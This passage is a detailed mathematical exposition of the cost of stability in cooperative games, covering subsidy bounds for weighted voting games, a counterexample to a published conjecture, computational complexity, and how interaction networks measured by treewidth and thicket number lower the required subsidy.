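With four players, four families have one decisive player, and four more are decided by a majority of three players, with the fourth irrelevant. The last four are versions of [2, 1, 1, 1; 3], in which the large player can win with any one of the others and the three small players can win together. Paying 2/3 to the large player and 1/3 to each small one is stable and totals 5/3. No smaller total is stable, because weights of 1/3 on each pair containing the large player and 2/3 on the coalition of the three small players are balanced and add up to 5/3.

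With five players, the 81 families are versions of only seven games, which differ in who holds which weight.

| Game | Versions | Stability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0, 0, 0; 1] | 5 | 1 |
| [1, 1, 1, 0, 0; 2] | 10 | 3/2 |
| [2, 1, 1, 1, 0; 3] | 20 | 5/3 |
| [1, 1, 1, 1, 1; 3] | 1 | 5/3 |
| [3, 1, 1, 1, 1; 4] | 5 | 7/4 |
| [2, 2, 1, 1, 1; 4] | 10 | 7/4 |
| [3, 2, 2, 1, 1; 5] | 30 | 9/5 |

The versions add up to 81, so none is missing. In every row, paying each player his or her weight divided by the quota is stable, since a winning coalition's weights add up to at least the quota. No game in the table can therefore have a ratio above 9/5. The last one reaches it with these balanced weights:

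- 1/5 on each of {1, 2} and {1, 3}
- 3/5 on {1, 4, 5}
- 2/5 on each of {2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 5}.

They add up to 9/5, so players with weights 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 need a subsidy of exactly 4/5 of the prize.

For six players, the two counts limit the ratio to 2, so there is no need to list all 2,646 families. If the smallest coalition with positive weight has at most two members, the ratio is at most 2, and if it has at least three, the ratio is at most 6/3 = 2. A game with four winning triples, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6}, reaches this limit. Any two triples share a player, and every player belongs to two of the four, so the total pay must be at least 4/2 = 2.

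| Players | Highest possible ratio | √n | A game that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/2 = 1.50 | 1.73 | [1, 1, 1; 2] |
| 4 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 2.00 | [2, 1, 1, 1; 3] |
| 5 | 9/5 = 1.80 | 2.24 | [3, 2, 2, 1, 1; 5] |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2.45 | Four overlapping triples |
| 7 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 | 2.65 | Fano plane |

The difference is proportionally larger in the subsidy than in the ratio. For five players, √n would allow a subsidy of 124% of v(N), while the most any superadditive game requires is 80%. For three to six players, a sponsor who budgets by √n sets aside about one and a half times the largest subsidy needed for any superadditive game. The four contractors with 2, 5, 8 and 12 trucks had a ratio of 2, above the 5/3 in the table, but their game isn't superadditive because two separate groups could each do the job. The worst cases for four and five players also exceed 2 − 2/(n + 1), which matters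 for a conjecture about weighted voting games.

### Ceilings and typical games

These figures are upper bounds, and the subsidy in a particular game may be far smaller. A superadditive game of any size can have a non-empty core and need no subsidy. The subsidy also varies widely among simple games without a veto player. In these games, every coalition that leaves out just one player wins. There are n such coalitions and each player belongs to n − 1 of them, so the total pay must be at least n/(n − 1) times the prize. With seven players, the subsidy is therefore at least 1/6 of the prize, which is enough if any six players can win but no five can. The Fano game also has seven players, but its subsidy is eight times as large.

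The Fano game is also sensitive to small changes. Suppose that players 1, 2 and 3 no longer form a winning triple, so a coalition must contain one of the other six triples to win. Each of these includes two of the players 4, 5, 6 and 7, so paying these four players 1/2 each is stable. The ratio falls from 7/3 to 2, and the subsidy falls from 4/3 to 1.

Outside simple games, breakaway groups usually earn less than the whole group does, which lowers the bound. The proof of the √n bound treats every coalition with positive weight as if it could earn all of v(N). Suppose no smaller coalition can earn more than a fraction c of v(N). If the core is empty, the grand coalition has no weight in the largest sum, because removing its weight and scaling up the others would give a larger sum. Every coalition with positive weight is then worth at most c × v(N), so the ratio is at most c√n. If c√n is 1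 or less, the core can't be empty, and no subsidy is needed.

For three players, the exact ceiling of 3/2 can replace √n. Each pair of the three firms earns 80% of what all three earn together, so the bound is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is their actual ratio. For ten players, if no breakaway group could earn more than half of v(N), the ratio is at most 1.58 instead of 3.16. If none could earn more than 31%, the sponsor needn't pay anything. A sponsor can therefore learn much more from an estimate of what the strongest breakaway group could earn than from the number of players.

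There is little evidence on how far real projects are from the ceilings. Bachrach and colleagues mention one set of tests, on the related problem of sharing the cost of a network that connects customers to a common source. Skorin-Kapov's 1995 method of dividing the bill covered at least 92% of the cost in every case tested. A later method by Jain and Vazirani guarantees covering only half the cost, although it must also prevent groups of customers from gaining by misreporting what the connection is worth to them.

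## Subsidies in weighted voting games

In a weighted voting game, whether a coalition wins depends only on its members' total weight, whereas in the Fano game it depends on exactly who they are. This keeps the subsidy below the value of the prize in every superadditive weighted voting game, however many players it has. Bachrach and colleagues mention that such games can describe the United Nations Security Council and the International Monetary Fund. The Security Council's five permanent members have vetoes, so a prize that depended on its vote would need no subsidy. Without a veto player, the subsidy depends on the quota and on how the weights are distributed.

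### Equal weights

Suppose n players have the same weight w and the quota is q. A coalition wins if it has at least q/w members. If q/w isn't a whole number, the smallest winning coalition has the next whole number of members, written ⌈q/w⌉. By the formula for interchangeable players, the stability ratio is then

n / ⌈q/w⌉

Bachrach and colleagues show that no smaller subsidy is enough, using only n coalitions. They arrange the players in a circle and take the n coalitions of s = ⌈q/w⌉ neighbors, one starting at each player. All of these coalitions win and each player belongs to s of them, so the total paid out must be at least n/s. With ten players who have one vote each and a quota of six, the proof uses only ten of the 210 six-player coalitions.

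A higher quota lowers the subsidy. For ten players with one vote each, the figures are as follows.

| Votes needed | Stability ratio | Subsidy, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 6 | 1.67 | 67% |
| 7 | 1.43 | 43% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 9 | 1.11 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0% |

With a quota of five, the game isn't superadditive, because two separate groups of five could both win. It is superadditive with a quota of six or more, and raising the quota from six to seven saves the sponsor more than any later one-vote increase. In a large body with equal votes, a two-thirds quota gives a ratio of about 1.5 and a three-quarters quota about 1.33. The disadvantage of a high quota is that small groups can block decisions, as any two players can when nine of ten votes are needed.

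A small change in the quota may not change the ratio. If each of the ten players has three votes, it takes four players to reach a quota of 10, 11 or 12, so the ratio is 2.5 in all three cases. At a quota of 13 it takes five players, and the ratio drops to 2.

With unequal weights, raising the quota can't increase the subsidy either, since it can only turn winning coalitions into losing ones.

### Why the ratio stays below 2

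A natural division pays each player their weight divided by the quota, which is always stable. If the quota is more than half of the total weight, this costs less than 2. But a game can be superadditive with a lower quota. Suppose three shareholders have 5, 4 and 4 votes and the quota is 6. Any two of them can win and nobody can win alone, so no two separate coalitions can both win. The game is therefore superadditive, although 6 is less than half of 13. Paying each shareholder their weight divided by the quota would cost 13/6, or about 2.17.

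Bachrach and colleagues prove that a total below 2 is always enough in a superadditive weighted voting game. Their payment rule reduces one player's pay:

1. If some player's weight reaches the quota, that player can win alone. Every other winning coalition has to overlap with this one, so the player has a veto and the ratio is 1. The remaining steps apply when there is no such player.
2. Find the lightest winning coalition, S, leaving out anyone with no weight. In the example, S consists of the two shareholders with 4 votes each.
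3. Choose the member of S with the least weight, j. Pay everyone except j his or her weight divided by the quota. The shareholder with 5 votes gets 5/6, and one of the others gets 4/6.
4. Pay j whatever brings the total for S to exactly 1. In the example this is 2/6, for a total of 11/6, or about 1.83.

The payment to j is positive because the other members of S can't reach the quota without j. The payments are also stable. A winning coalition R that excludes j receives its weight divided by the quota, which is at least 1. If R includes j, its other members weigh at least as much as the other members of S, because S is the lightest winning coalition, so R receives at least as much as S.

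The members of S receive a total of 1. By superadditivity, the players outside S form a losing coalition, so their total weight is less than the quota and their combined payments are less than 1. The payments to all players therefore add up to less than 2.

Dividing by the weight of S instead of the quota gives a shorter proof. Every winning coalition weighs at least as much as S and so receives at least 1, while the players outside S together weigh less than S and receive less than 1. This rule never costs more than the original. For the three shareholders it pays 5/8, 4/8 and 4/8, a total of 1.625. The minimum is 1.5, because any two of the three can win.

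For a hundred players, the general bound for superadditive games allows a ratio of 10, which means a subsidy of nine times the prize. If the game is also a weighted voting game, the subsidy must be less than the prize. Without superadditivity, the subsidy can exceed this limit, as in the game of the ten contractors, which is the weighted voting game [1, 1, …, 1; 1] and has a ratio of 10.

### The conjecture that equal weights are the worst case

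A simple majority game with n equal votes, where n is odd, has a ratio of 2 − 2/(n + 1). In 2018, Bachrach and colleagues conjectured that no superadditive weighted voting game with n players has a higher ratio. The conjecture fails for four players, and a reader can check the counterexample by hand. The counterexample doesn't come from a published correction, although one may exist.

The game is [2, 1, 1, 1; 3], one of the worst cases for four players in the previous section. Its ratio is exactly 5/3, which exceeds the conjectured maximum of 8/5.

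The same pattern works for any larger number of players. Give one player a weight of n − 2 and the other n − 1 players a weight of 1 each, with a quota of n − 1. The large player needs one partner, and the small players can win without the large one only if they all join, so any two winning coalitions overlap and the game is superadditive. Paying each player his or her weight divided by the quota costs

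(2n − 3) / (n − 1) = 2 − 1/(n − 1)

The matching lower bound comes from giving a weight of 1/(n − 1) to each pair that contains the large player and (n − 2)/(n − 1) to the coalition of all the small players. The large player belongs to all n − 1 pairs, and each small player belongs to one pair and to the coalition of small players, so these weights are balanced. They add up to 2 − 1/(n − 1), the same number as the upper bound. This exceeds 2 − 2/(n + 1) whenever there are four or more players, so the conjecture is false in all those cases. For ten players, the subsidy is 89% of the prize, compared with the conjectured maximum of 82%.

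Games with one large player aren't always the worst case either. With five players, the pattern gives a ratio of 7/4, while [3, 2, 2, 1, 1; 5] has a ratio of 9/5. For small numbers of players, the theorem that the ratio is below 2 leads to the exact maximum. Some cheapest stable payment lies at a corner of the set of stable payments. At a corner, the positive payments are the only solution to a set of at most n equations, each setting the total paid to some winning coalition equal to 1. Each coefficient is 1 if the player belongs to the coalition and 0 otherwise. By Cramer's rule, the payments are fractions with a common denominator d, the determinant of the coefficients. Their total is also a fraction with denominator d, and since it is below 2, it is at most 2 − 1/d.

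*Trading Transforms of Non-weighted Simple Games and Integer Weights* (2021) lists the largest determinants of n-by-n matrices of zeros and ones, which are needed here and which Muroga used in 1971 to bound the size of voting weights. The largest determinant is 2 for n = 3, 3 for n = 4, 5 for n = 5 and 9 for n = 6. The resulting limits are all attainable.

| Players | Conjectured maximum | One large player | Actual maximum | A game that reaches it |
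|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/2 = 1.50 | 3/2 = 1.50 | 3/2 = 1.50 | [1, 1, 1; 2] |
| 4 | 8/5 = 1.60 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | [2, 1, 1, 1; 3] |
| 5 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 7/4 = 1.75 | 9/5 = 1.80 | [3, 2, 2, 1, 1; 5] |
| 6 | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | 9/5 = 1.80 | 17/9 ≈ 1.89 | [5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1; 9] |

In the six-player game, paying each player his or her weight divided by 9 costs 17/9. These balanced weights show that nothing less is enough:

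- 1/9 on {1, 2}
- 5/9 on {1, 3, 6}
- 3/9 on {1, 4, 5}
- 2/9 on each of {2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 5}
- 4/9 on {2, 4, 5, 6}.

Each coalition has exactly 9 votes, which is the quota. For seven players, the largest determinant is 32, which limits the ratio to 2 − 1/32, but the argument doesn't show whether any game reaches that limit. A sponsor who wants a safe figure for a larger group can use 2.

### How far a game is from being weighted

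A voting rule defined without weights may still be equivalent to a weighted one. The stability ratio shows whether equivalent weights exist for constant-sum games, in which either a coalition or its complement (all the other players) wins, but never both. If such a game has a ratio below 2, its cheapest stable payments can serve as voting weights with a quota of 1. Every winning coalition receives at least 1. If a coalition loses, the players outside it win and receive at least 1, which leaves less than 1 for the losers. Conversely, a constant-sum game with a ratio of 2 or more can't be a weighted voting game, because constant-sum games are superadditive and superadditive weighted voting games have ratios below 2. The Fano game is constant-sum and has a ratio of 7/3, so no choice of weights and quota can reproduce it.

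A superadditive game that is almost a weighted voting game has a ratio of at most about 2. In *Large player classes and approximately weighted voting*, Einy and Haimanko (2026) measure how close a game is to being weighted, using weights that add up to 1. They choose the weights to minimize ε, the weight of the heaviest losing coalition minus that of the lightest winning one. If ε is negative, the game is a weighted voting game. In a superadditive game, the complement of the lightest winning coalition loses, so it can outweigh that coalition by at most ε. The lightest winning coalition must then weigh at least (1 − ε)/2. Dividing all the weights by this number gives a stable payment, so the ratio is at most 2/(1 − ε).

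One of their examples has ten players whose weights add up to 449. A coalition wins if its weight is 224 or at least 226, but loses if its weight is 225. No other choice of weights removes this anomaly, and the smallest possible ε is 1/449. The ratio is 449/224, or about 2.004.

Einy and Haimanko also prove a limit on ε for games in which at least one of any two coalitions can replace the other without turning a win into a loss, whichever outside players join them. If the players fall into d classes of interchangeable players and the smallest class has m members, then ε is at most (log₂ d + 2)/m. With four classes of at least 40 players each, ε is at most 0.1, so the ratio for a superadditive game of this kind is at most 2.23. The general bound is far higher, at √160, or about 12.6, for 160 players.

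Freixas and Kurz connect the cost of stability to another measure of distance, the critical threshold value. This is the lowest possible weight of the heaviest losing coalition when weights are non-negative and every winning coalition weighs at least 1, or 1 if that lowest weight is less than 1. It is never greater than the stability ratio, because the cheapest stable payments can serve as weights, and no losing coalition can then weigh more than the total paid out. A simple game with a high critical threshold value therefore needs a large subsidy, but a large subsidy doesn't imply a high critical threshold value. For example, the ten contractors who can each win alone have a stability ratio of 10 and a critical threshold value of 1.

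Freixas and Kurz proved that the critical threshold value is at most n/3 for three or more players and conjectured a limit of about n/4. Hof, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *Simple Games versus Weighted Voting Games*, proved that it is at most n/4 for every simple game. Their proof starts from the stable payments p₁, …, pₙ with the smallest sum of squares. For any other stable payments q₁, …, qₙ, the sum Σ pᵢqᵢ is then at least Σ pᵢ². If L is a losing coalition, every winning coalition has a member outside L, so paying 1 to each player outside L and nothing to the others is stable. With these payments as q, the sum Σ pᵢqᵢ is what the players outside L receive under p. The members of L therefore receive at most Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ² = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Each term is at most 1/4, so the sum is at most n/4.

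The limit is exact when an even number of players, at least four, sit in a circle and any two neighbors can win. With 20 players, the circle divides into ten neighboring pairs that must each receive at least 1, so the total is at least 10. The players in alternate seats form a losing coalition, and one of the two such coalitions must receive at least half of the total. The critical threshold value is 5 and the stability ratio is 10.

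When the smallest winning coalitions are all pairs, the subsidy is easy to calculate because the linear program needs only one constraint for each pair. But Hof and colleagues show that calculating the critical threshold value is NP-hard even then, because it involves finding the heaviest losing coalition.

### Calculating the subsidy from the weights

Bachrach and colleagues proved in 2009 that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a given subsidy is enough in a weighted voting game. A negative answer therefore always has a short proof, and a fast method for this problem would yield fast methods for every other problem whose negative answers have short proofs.

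Bachrach and colleagues show this with Partition, a standard hard problem that asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. If the numbers add up to 2K, use them as weights and set the quota at K. There are two possibilities:

- If an equal split exists, both groups win. Each must receive at least 1, so the subsidy is at least 1.
- If no equal split exists, no coalition weighs exactly K, and every winning coalition weighs at least K + 1. Paying each player his or her weight divided by K + 1 is stable and costs 2K/(K + 1). The subsidy is at most (K − 1)/(K + 1), which is less than 1.

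Anyone who could quickly tell whether a subsidy of (K − 1)/(K + 1) is enough could therefore solve Partition just as quickly. For example, the numbers 8, 6, 5 and 3 add up to 22 and split into 8 + 3 and 6 + 5, so the game [8, 6, 5, 3; 11] needs a subsidy of 1. If the 8 becomes a 10, the total is 24 and no group adds up to 12. The game [10, 6, 5, 3; 12] has the same winning coalitions as [2, 1, 1, 1; 3], so it needs a subsidy of only 2/3.

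Checking whether a proposed payment is stable is coNP-complete too. It requires finding the worst-paid winning coalition, which amounts to the knapsack problem of reaching a given weight with the lowest total payment. The check is just as hard in network flow games that contain a voting game.

These results rely on large weights, such as share counts in the millions. If the weights are small whole numbers, a dynamic program finds the worst-paid winning coalition quickly. It goes through the players one at a time and records, for each possible total weight, the smallest total payment to any coalition of that weight. It updates an entry whenever adding the current player to a lighter coalition gives the same weight with a smaller total payment.

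In the game [2, 1, 1, 1; 3], suppose a sponsor relies on the conjectured maximum of 1.6 and proposes payments of 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The program fills in this table.

| Players considered | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 0.7 | – | – | – |
| First two | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | – | – |
| First three | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | – |
| All four | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

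The last row shows that some coalition with a weight of 3 receives only 0.9. It consists of the three small players, who would do better by leaving. The dynamic program can serve as the separation oracle for the ellipsoid method, which then finds the smallest sufficient subsidy. With 50 players and weights of at most 100, the table has no more than 250,000 entries, far fewer than there are coalitions.

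For large weights, Bachrach and colleagues give an approximation scheme. The sponsor chooses a margin, such as 1%, and the method finds a sufficient subsidy that exceeds the minimum by no more than that percentage. The running time grows polynomially with the number of players, the number of digits in the weights and the inverse of the margin, so reducing the margin to a tenth of its size makes the computation longer but still feasible.

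The scheme rounds the payments instead of the weights. Rounding ten players' payments up to multiples of 0.0001 increases the total by at most 0.001. A coalition's pay can then take only about 10,000 values below 1. For each of these values, a dynamic program can record the greatest weight of any coalition with that pay and check whether that weight reaches the quota. The number of digits in the weights hardly affects the amount of computation.

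Rounding limits the error to a fixed amount, which could be a large percentage of a very small subsidy. However, the subsidy in a simple game is either zero or at least 1/n of the prize. The scheme first looks for a veto player by removing each player in turn and checking whether the others reach the quota. If there is no veto player, an error of at most 1/n of the chosen margin is small enough. For ten players and a margin of 1%, the scheme must find the subsidy to within 0.001 of the prize.

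A sponsor can also avoid the search by paying each player their weight divided by the quota, capped at 1. These payments are always stable, and Bachrach and colleagues prove that their total is at most twice the minimum needed for stability, even if the game isn't superadditive. For the contractors with 2, 5, 8 and 12 trucks and a quota of 10, the payments are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They total 2.5, while the minimum is 2.

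The proof compares what the rule pays with what any stable payment must give. Players who can win alone receive 1 in both cases. The proof divides the other players into groups, adding players to a group until it reaches the quota and then starting the next. Every completed group weighs less than twice the quota, because it was below the quota before its last member joined and that member also weighs less than the quota. The rule therefore pays each completed group less than 2, and a stable payment must give it at least 1.

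Some players may be left over in a group that doesn't reach the quota. If there are no completed groups, one player must be able to win alone, and the rule pays the leftover players less than 1, which is less than that player receives. Otherwise, we combine the leftover players with the heaviest completed group. If together they weigh at most twice the quota, the rule pays them at most 2, and the completed group alone must receive at least 1. If they weigh more, we divide them into three parts: the last player to join the completed group, the rest of that group, and the leftover players. Any two parts can win together, so by the same counting as for the three men with the trunk, the three parts must receive at least 3/2 in total. The rule pays them less than 3, because they weigh less than three times the quota.

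The factor of 2 applies only to the total paid out, so the subsidy itself can be much higher than necessary. If two players have 99 votes each and the quota is 100, both have a veto, so no subsidy is needed. The rule still pays each player 0.99, which requires a subsidy of 0.98. A sponsor can avoid this particular mistake by checking for veto players first.

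## How limits on who can deal with whom lower the subsidy

The bounds so far are for games in which any group of players can leave together. In practice some groups can't, for instance because their members can only negotiate through someone who is staying. The sponsor doesn't have to satisfy these groups, so their constraints drop out of the linear program. Limits on who can leave can therefore lower the subsidy but never raise it.

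In the standard model, which Roger Myerson proposed in 1977, an interaction network is a graph with a point for each player and a link between any two players who can deal with each other directly. A group can leave together only if it is connected, meaning its members can all reach one another through links inside the group.

The three firms that earn 20 alone, 80 in a pair and 100 together need a subsidy of 20 when every pair can leave. Suppose firms 1 and 3 can deal with each other only through firm 2. Payments of 20, 60 and 20 are now stable, because the two pairs that can still leave each receive exactly 80. These payments add up to 100, so the firms need no subsidy. Firm 2 gets three times as much as either of the others, since neither can form a pair without it.

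A missing link can have the same effect even when nothing prevents the players from talking. Suppose two groups with no link between them earn no more together than apart. Payments that satisfy each group then satisfy both together, so the combined group adds no constraint. Meir, Zick and colleagues (2013) point out in *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks* that many games defined on graphs have this property. One example is a game in which linked players earn money by pairing up.

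The bounds below assume that the game is superadditive before any limits apply. Without superadditivity, limits may not lower the subsidy. For example, Meir and colleagues noted in 2011 that if every player can win alone, the ratio is n even when only single players can leave.

### Small groups and separate blocs

Large groups are often harder to organize than small ones. If only coalitions with at most k members can leave, the 2011 paper shows that the stability ratio is at most k or √n, whichever is smaller. The √n bound for superadditive games still holds because there are fewer constraints. For the other part, a method that Bousquet, Li and Vetta (2018), in *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs*, use for small coalitions gives a short proof:

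1. Find the most valuable coalition that can leave, and pay each of its members the coalition's whole value.
2. Do the same for the most valuable coalition that contains nobody the sponsor has already paid. Repeat until no such coalition remains.

Any coalition S that is able to leave shares a member with at least one of the chosen coalitions. The first such coalition chosen is worth at least as much as S, because the sponsor could have chosen S instead. A single shared member therefore receives enough to satisfy S. The chosen coalitions don't overlap one another, so by superadditivity their values add up to at most v(N). The sponsor pays each of these values at most k times, so the total is at most k × v(N).

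With a thousand players and breakaway groups of at most three, the ratio is at most 3, compared with a bound of √n, or about 32, when group size is unlimited. For groups of at most k, the bound of k is nearly exact, since a projective plane whose lines have k members gives a ratio of k − 1 + 1/k. For pairs, Meir and colleagues lower the bound from 2 to 1.5, which is the ratio in the example of the three men with the trunk.

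In other cases the players belong to fixed blocs, and only members of the same bloc can leave together. The sponsor can then stabilize each bloc separately. Stabilizing a bloc of b members takes total payments of at most √b times the bloc's value, and by superadditivity the values of all the blocs add up to at most v(N). The ratio is therefore at most the square root of the largest bloc's size. For a hundred players in 25 blocs of four, this bound is 2 instead of 10, and the exact worst case for four players lowers it to 5/3. If the blocs are pairs, the players need no subsidy, because a superadditive game with two players always has a non-empty core.

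### Trees and rings

No subsidy is needed if the network is a tree, meaning it is connected and has no cycles. Herings and colleagues (2008) trace this result to a 1982 paper by Kaneko and Wooders and a 1992 paper by Le Breton and others. They also describe a payment rule by Gabrielle Demange that always produces a stable division. Any player can be the head, which turns the tree into a hierarchy. A player's branch consists of that player and everyone below. Each player receives the value of his or her branch minus the values of the branches directly below it.

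The payments within any branch add up to the branch's value, so the whole scheme costs v(N). Any connected group S has a highest-placed member r, whose branch consists of S and some separate branches that hang below S. Those hanging branches receive exactly their values, so S receives the value of r's branch minus the values of the hanging branches. By superadditivity, this is at least v(S).

With firm 2 as the head, the rule pays firms 1 and 3 their own 20 each and leaves firm 2 with 100 − 40 = 60, as before. The division can be very unequal. If the three men with the trunk can only deal with each other through the man in the middle, he gets the trunk's whole value. In *On group stability in hierarchies and networks*, Demange uses the result to explain why hierarchies are so common. They let a group coordinate efficiently without giving every subgroup the power to block an agreement.

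A network with a single cycle may need a subsidy, but the ratio is at most 2. Meir and colleagues prove this by paying v(N) to any one player on the cycle, which satisfies every group that includes that player. Without that player the network has no cycles, so satisfying the remaining groups costs at most another v(N).

Their example of a game close to this limit is simple majority among n players in a ring. Let s be the size of the smallest majority. The n sets of s neighbors, which were enough to establish the ratio for equal votes, can all still leave, so the ratio remains n/s. That equals

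- 2 − 2/(n + 1) if n is odd
- 2 − 4/(n + 2) if n is even.

The 2011 paper instead prints the formulas 2 − 2/(n + 2) and 2 − 1/(n + 1), which don't match its own construction. For three players, the first formula gives 1.6, but the ratio is 1.5.

The size of the subsidy can also depend on a single link. If 101 players can all deal with one another, they have 5,050 links, and simple majority gives a ratio of 1.98. Removing 4,949 links to leave a ring of 101 doesn't change the ratio. Removing one more turns the ring into a line, where every connected majority includes the middle player. That player therefore has a veto, and the subsidy falls from 98% of the prize to zero.

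### Treewidth

Most networks have more than one cycle. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. To calculate it, put the players into overlapping groups, which graph theorists call bags, and connect the bags to form a tree. Every player must be in at least one bag, and the bags must follow two rules:

- Any two linked players are together in at least one bag.
- The bags that contain a given player form a connected piece of the tree.

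The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus 1, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. For five players in a ring, the bags {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 4, 5}, connected in that order, follow both rules. Each of the five links lies inside a bag, player 1 is in all three bags, and players 3 and 4 are each in two neighboring ones. The largest bag has three players, so the width is 2. No arrangement has a smaller width, so the treewidth is also 2. A tree has a treewidth of 1, because each bag only needs to hold the two ends of one link. If all n players are linked to one another, they must share a bag, so the treewidth is n − 1.

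In 2013, Meir and colleagues proved that the ratio is never more than the treewidth plus 1. For a simple game, they calculate payments as follows:

1. Choose one bag as the top of the tree and go through the bags from the bottom up.
2. At each bag, check whether the remaining players in it and below it include a connected winning group.
3. If they do, pay 1 to every remaining player in that bag. Then delete everyone in the bag and below it from the whole tree.

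Suppose that any three neighbors in the ring of five can win, and that {1, 4, 5} is the top bag. The first bag, {1, 2, 3}, contains a winning group, so these three players receive 1 each and drop out. Players 4 and 5 can't win without them, so the procedure ends with a total of 3. These payments are stable because every set of three neighbors includes player 1, 2 or 3, but the minimum stable total is 5/3.

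The payments are always stable because every connected winning group contains a player who receives 1. Linked members share a bag, so the bags that contain the group's members form one connected piece of the tree. By the time the sponsor finishes with the highest of these bags, it must have deleted a member, because if the whole group is still present there, the sponsor starts deleting its members. The first bag where the sponsor deletes a member must contain someone from the group. Otherwise all of the group's bags would lie below it, and the sponsor would already have deleted a member at the highest of them. The group member in that first bag receives 1.

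The limit on the total payment comes from counting the bags where the sponsor pays. In each one, at most treewidth + 1 players receive 1, and the players who then drop out include a winning group. These winning groups share no members, so the players could earn 1 for each group by splitting up. The total payment is therefore at most (treewidth + 1) times the most the players could earn in separate groups. In a superadditive game, those earnings are at most v(N). A superadditive simple game can't have two winning groups with no members in common, so the sponsor pays the members of only one bag.

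Meir and colleagues break other games into simple ones. They let ε be the smallest positive value of any connected coalition and treat every connected coalition with a positive value as winning. They multiply the resulting payments by ε, reduce each coalition's value by the amount it receives, stopping at zero, and then repeat the process. Each round reduces at least one coalition's remaining value to zero, so the process ends, and the combined payments stay within the same bound.

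Any network with a treewidth of 2 has a ratio of at most 3, however many players it has. The bound is most useful for large groups. With a thousand players, it is lower than √n for any treewidth up to 30, but with ten players, only for a treewidth of 1 or 2. The bound also applies when players deal with one another in committees of three or more instead of in pairs. To use it, the sponsor draws a link between every two members of the same committee and finds the treewidth of the resulting network.

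A low treewidth doesn't make the exact subsidy easy to calculate. Suppose two players are linked to everyone else and the others aren't linked to each other. The treewidth is 2, because each bag can hold these two players and one other. But any group that includes either of the two is connected, so the number of constraints doubles with each additional player. According to Meir and colleagues, finding the minimum subsidy is computationally hard even for networks with a treewidth of 2.

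### Networks that reach the bound

For every treewidth of 2 or more, the 2013 paper describes a superadditive simple game whose ratio is exactly the treewidth plus 1. The smallest has 24 players. Three are hubs, and each pair of hubs has seven intermediaries linked to both. The treewidth is 2 because one bag can hold the three hubs, and every other bag can hold one intermediary and the two hubs linked to it.

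The seven intermediaries between two hubs form the seven triples of a Fano plane, so any two triples share a player. A hub wins if it has one complete triple from each of the two sets of intermediaries it is linked to, so the smallest winning coalitions have seven members. Any two winning coalitions overlap, because if they have different hubs, each contains a triple from the set between those hubs.

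Paying each hub 1 is stable and costs 3. To show that nothing less is enough, average what a hub's smallest winning coalitions receive. The hub is in all of them and each of its intermediaries is in 3/7 of them, so the hub's pay plus 3/7 of its intermediaries' pay must be at least 1. Adding this up for the three hubs counts each intermediary twice:

(pay of the hubs) + 6/7 × (pay of the intermediaries) ≥ 3

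The total pay is at least the left side, so the ratio is exactly 3 and the sponsor must add twice the prize.

Some networks allow a slightly lower bound. If the bags have to form a line instead of a branching tree, the smallest possible width is called the pathwidth, and Meir and colleagues show that the ratio is at most the pathwidth, without the extra 1. This is easiest to see in a superadditive simple game in which nobody can win alone. If the bags exchange one player at a time along the line, every connected winning group spans the same two neighboring bags, for some choice of those two. Each of these groups must have a member who is in both bags, so it is enough to pay the players in both, and their number is at most the pathwidth. For a ring the pathwidth is 2, which gives the same limit as before. But the pathwidth is usually larger than the treewidth, and the bound is an improvement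 only when the two are equal.

The number of links per player does not limit the subsidy in this way. In 2011, Meir and colleagues conjectured that the ratio never exceeds the largest number of links any player has. Two years later, Meir and a partly different team refuted this with three-dimensional grids, in which nobody has more than six links. They replaced each player in an arbitrary superadditive simple game with a cube of grid points and joined the cubes by paths that don't cross. The new game needs at least as large a subsidy as the original, so the ratio can be as high as we like.

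A flat grid, where nobody has more than four links, refutes the conjecture. Bousquet and colleagues study groups that consist of one whole row and one whole column. Any two of these groups overlap, because the row of one crosses the column of the other. Suppose a coalition wins if it contains such a group. An 8-by-8 grid has 64 groups of 15 members each, and each player belongs to 15 of them. The ratio is therefore 64/15, or about 4.27, which is more than 4. Larger grids have higher ratios, although still nobody has more than four links. By contrast, a star with one player linked to 99 others is a tree and needs no subsidy.

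### Thickets

The treewidth bound is too high for some simple networks. It allows a ratio of 2 for trees and 3 for a ring, when the true limits are 1 and 2. Bousquet and colleagues replace treewidth with a measure that gives the right limit in both cases.

A thicket is a collection of connected groups in which every two groups share a member. The winning groups that can leave in a superadditive simple game have this property. The hitting size of a thicket is the smallest number of players needed to include a member of every group, and the thicket number of a network is the largest hitting size of any thicket in it. In a tree, all the groups in a thicket share at least one member, so the thicket number is 1.

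Bousquet and colleagues use vine decompositions to find an upper limit on the thicket number. These are like the tree arrangements above, except that two linked players may be in neighboring bags instead of the same bag. The vinewidth is the size of the largest bag in the best such arrangement, without subtracting 1. For the ring of five, the bags {1}, {2, 5} and {3, 4} form a vine decomposition, so the vinewidth is at most 2. The payment procedure also works with vine decompositions, so its total payment in a superadditive simple game is never more than the vinewidth times v(N). Bousquet and colleagues extend this limit to all superadditive games and prove that the vinewidth always equals the thicket number.

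If coalition values are whole numbers and the sponsor can pay only in whole units, the highest possible ratio equals the thicket number. A game reaches this ratio if the groups in the thicket with the largest hitting size win, because each group must then have a member who receives at least 1. Fractional payments can be much cheaper. Under simple majority with 101 players who can all deal with one another, a sponsor who can't pay fractions has to give 1 to each of 51 players, because any 51 unpaid players could leave and win. With fractions, a total of about 1.98 is enough.

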